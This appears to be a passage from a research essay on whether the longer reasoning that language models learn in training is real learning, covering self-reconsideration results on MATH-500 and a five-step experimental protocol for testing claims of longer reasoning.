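A model may change strategy mainly when an attempt is already failing, so the remaining 6.2 points do not show that changing strategy does harm. To find out whether changing strategy helps, an experimenter has to control when the model does it.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did this by asking Qwen2.5-1.5B to reconsider after it had answered. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The gain was larger on the responses where the model was least certain, as measured by how widely it spread its probability over possible next tokens. A second pass without the instruction would show how much of the gain came from being told to reconsider.

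The model corrected about 23% of its wrong first answers (50,574) and changed about 23% of its right ones to wrong (23,500). Accuracy rose because two thirds of the first answers were wrong. On questions that the model usually answers correctly, the same rates would lower accuracy.

This supports the view that checking helps more on hard questions, and it fits the drop in AIME accuracy when DOT training made the 32-billion-parameter model too brief. Feng and colleagues also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more often right on mathematics when it spent a larger share of its reasoning reviewing earlier steps, although most of the other models showed the opposite. More checking on hard questions could therefore be real learning, which an experimenter would miss by counting every "wait" as padding.

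### A protocol for claims of longer reasoning

A paper that claims its model learned to reason longer could support the claim as follows.

1. Before training, choose a fixed set of test questions and sample at least 16 responses to each. Sort the questions into those the model always, sometimes and never solves, and keep these groups for the whole study.
2. At several checkpoints, report length and accuracy for each group of questions. Compare right and wrong answers within the same question, and report how many responses hit the token limit and how many repeat long passages. Keep truncated responses in the totals.
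3. Test the early and late checkpoints at the same series of token limits, including one high enough for nearly all responses to finish. If the late checkpoint is equally accurate with much less room than it normally uses, the rest of its length is not helping.
4. Repeat the training with a different loss average and with a penalty on length for questions the model always solves, using several seeds. Include runs with other rewards, such as random ones, to measure what training does by itself.
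5. Use words such as "wait" only to find passages worth testing. Delete the added checks from finished reasoning on hard questions, let the model continue from that point, and do the same after deleting other passages of equal length. If accuracy falls more when the checks are missing, the model was using them to reach its answers.
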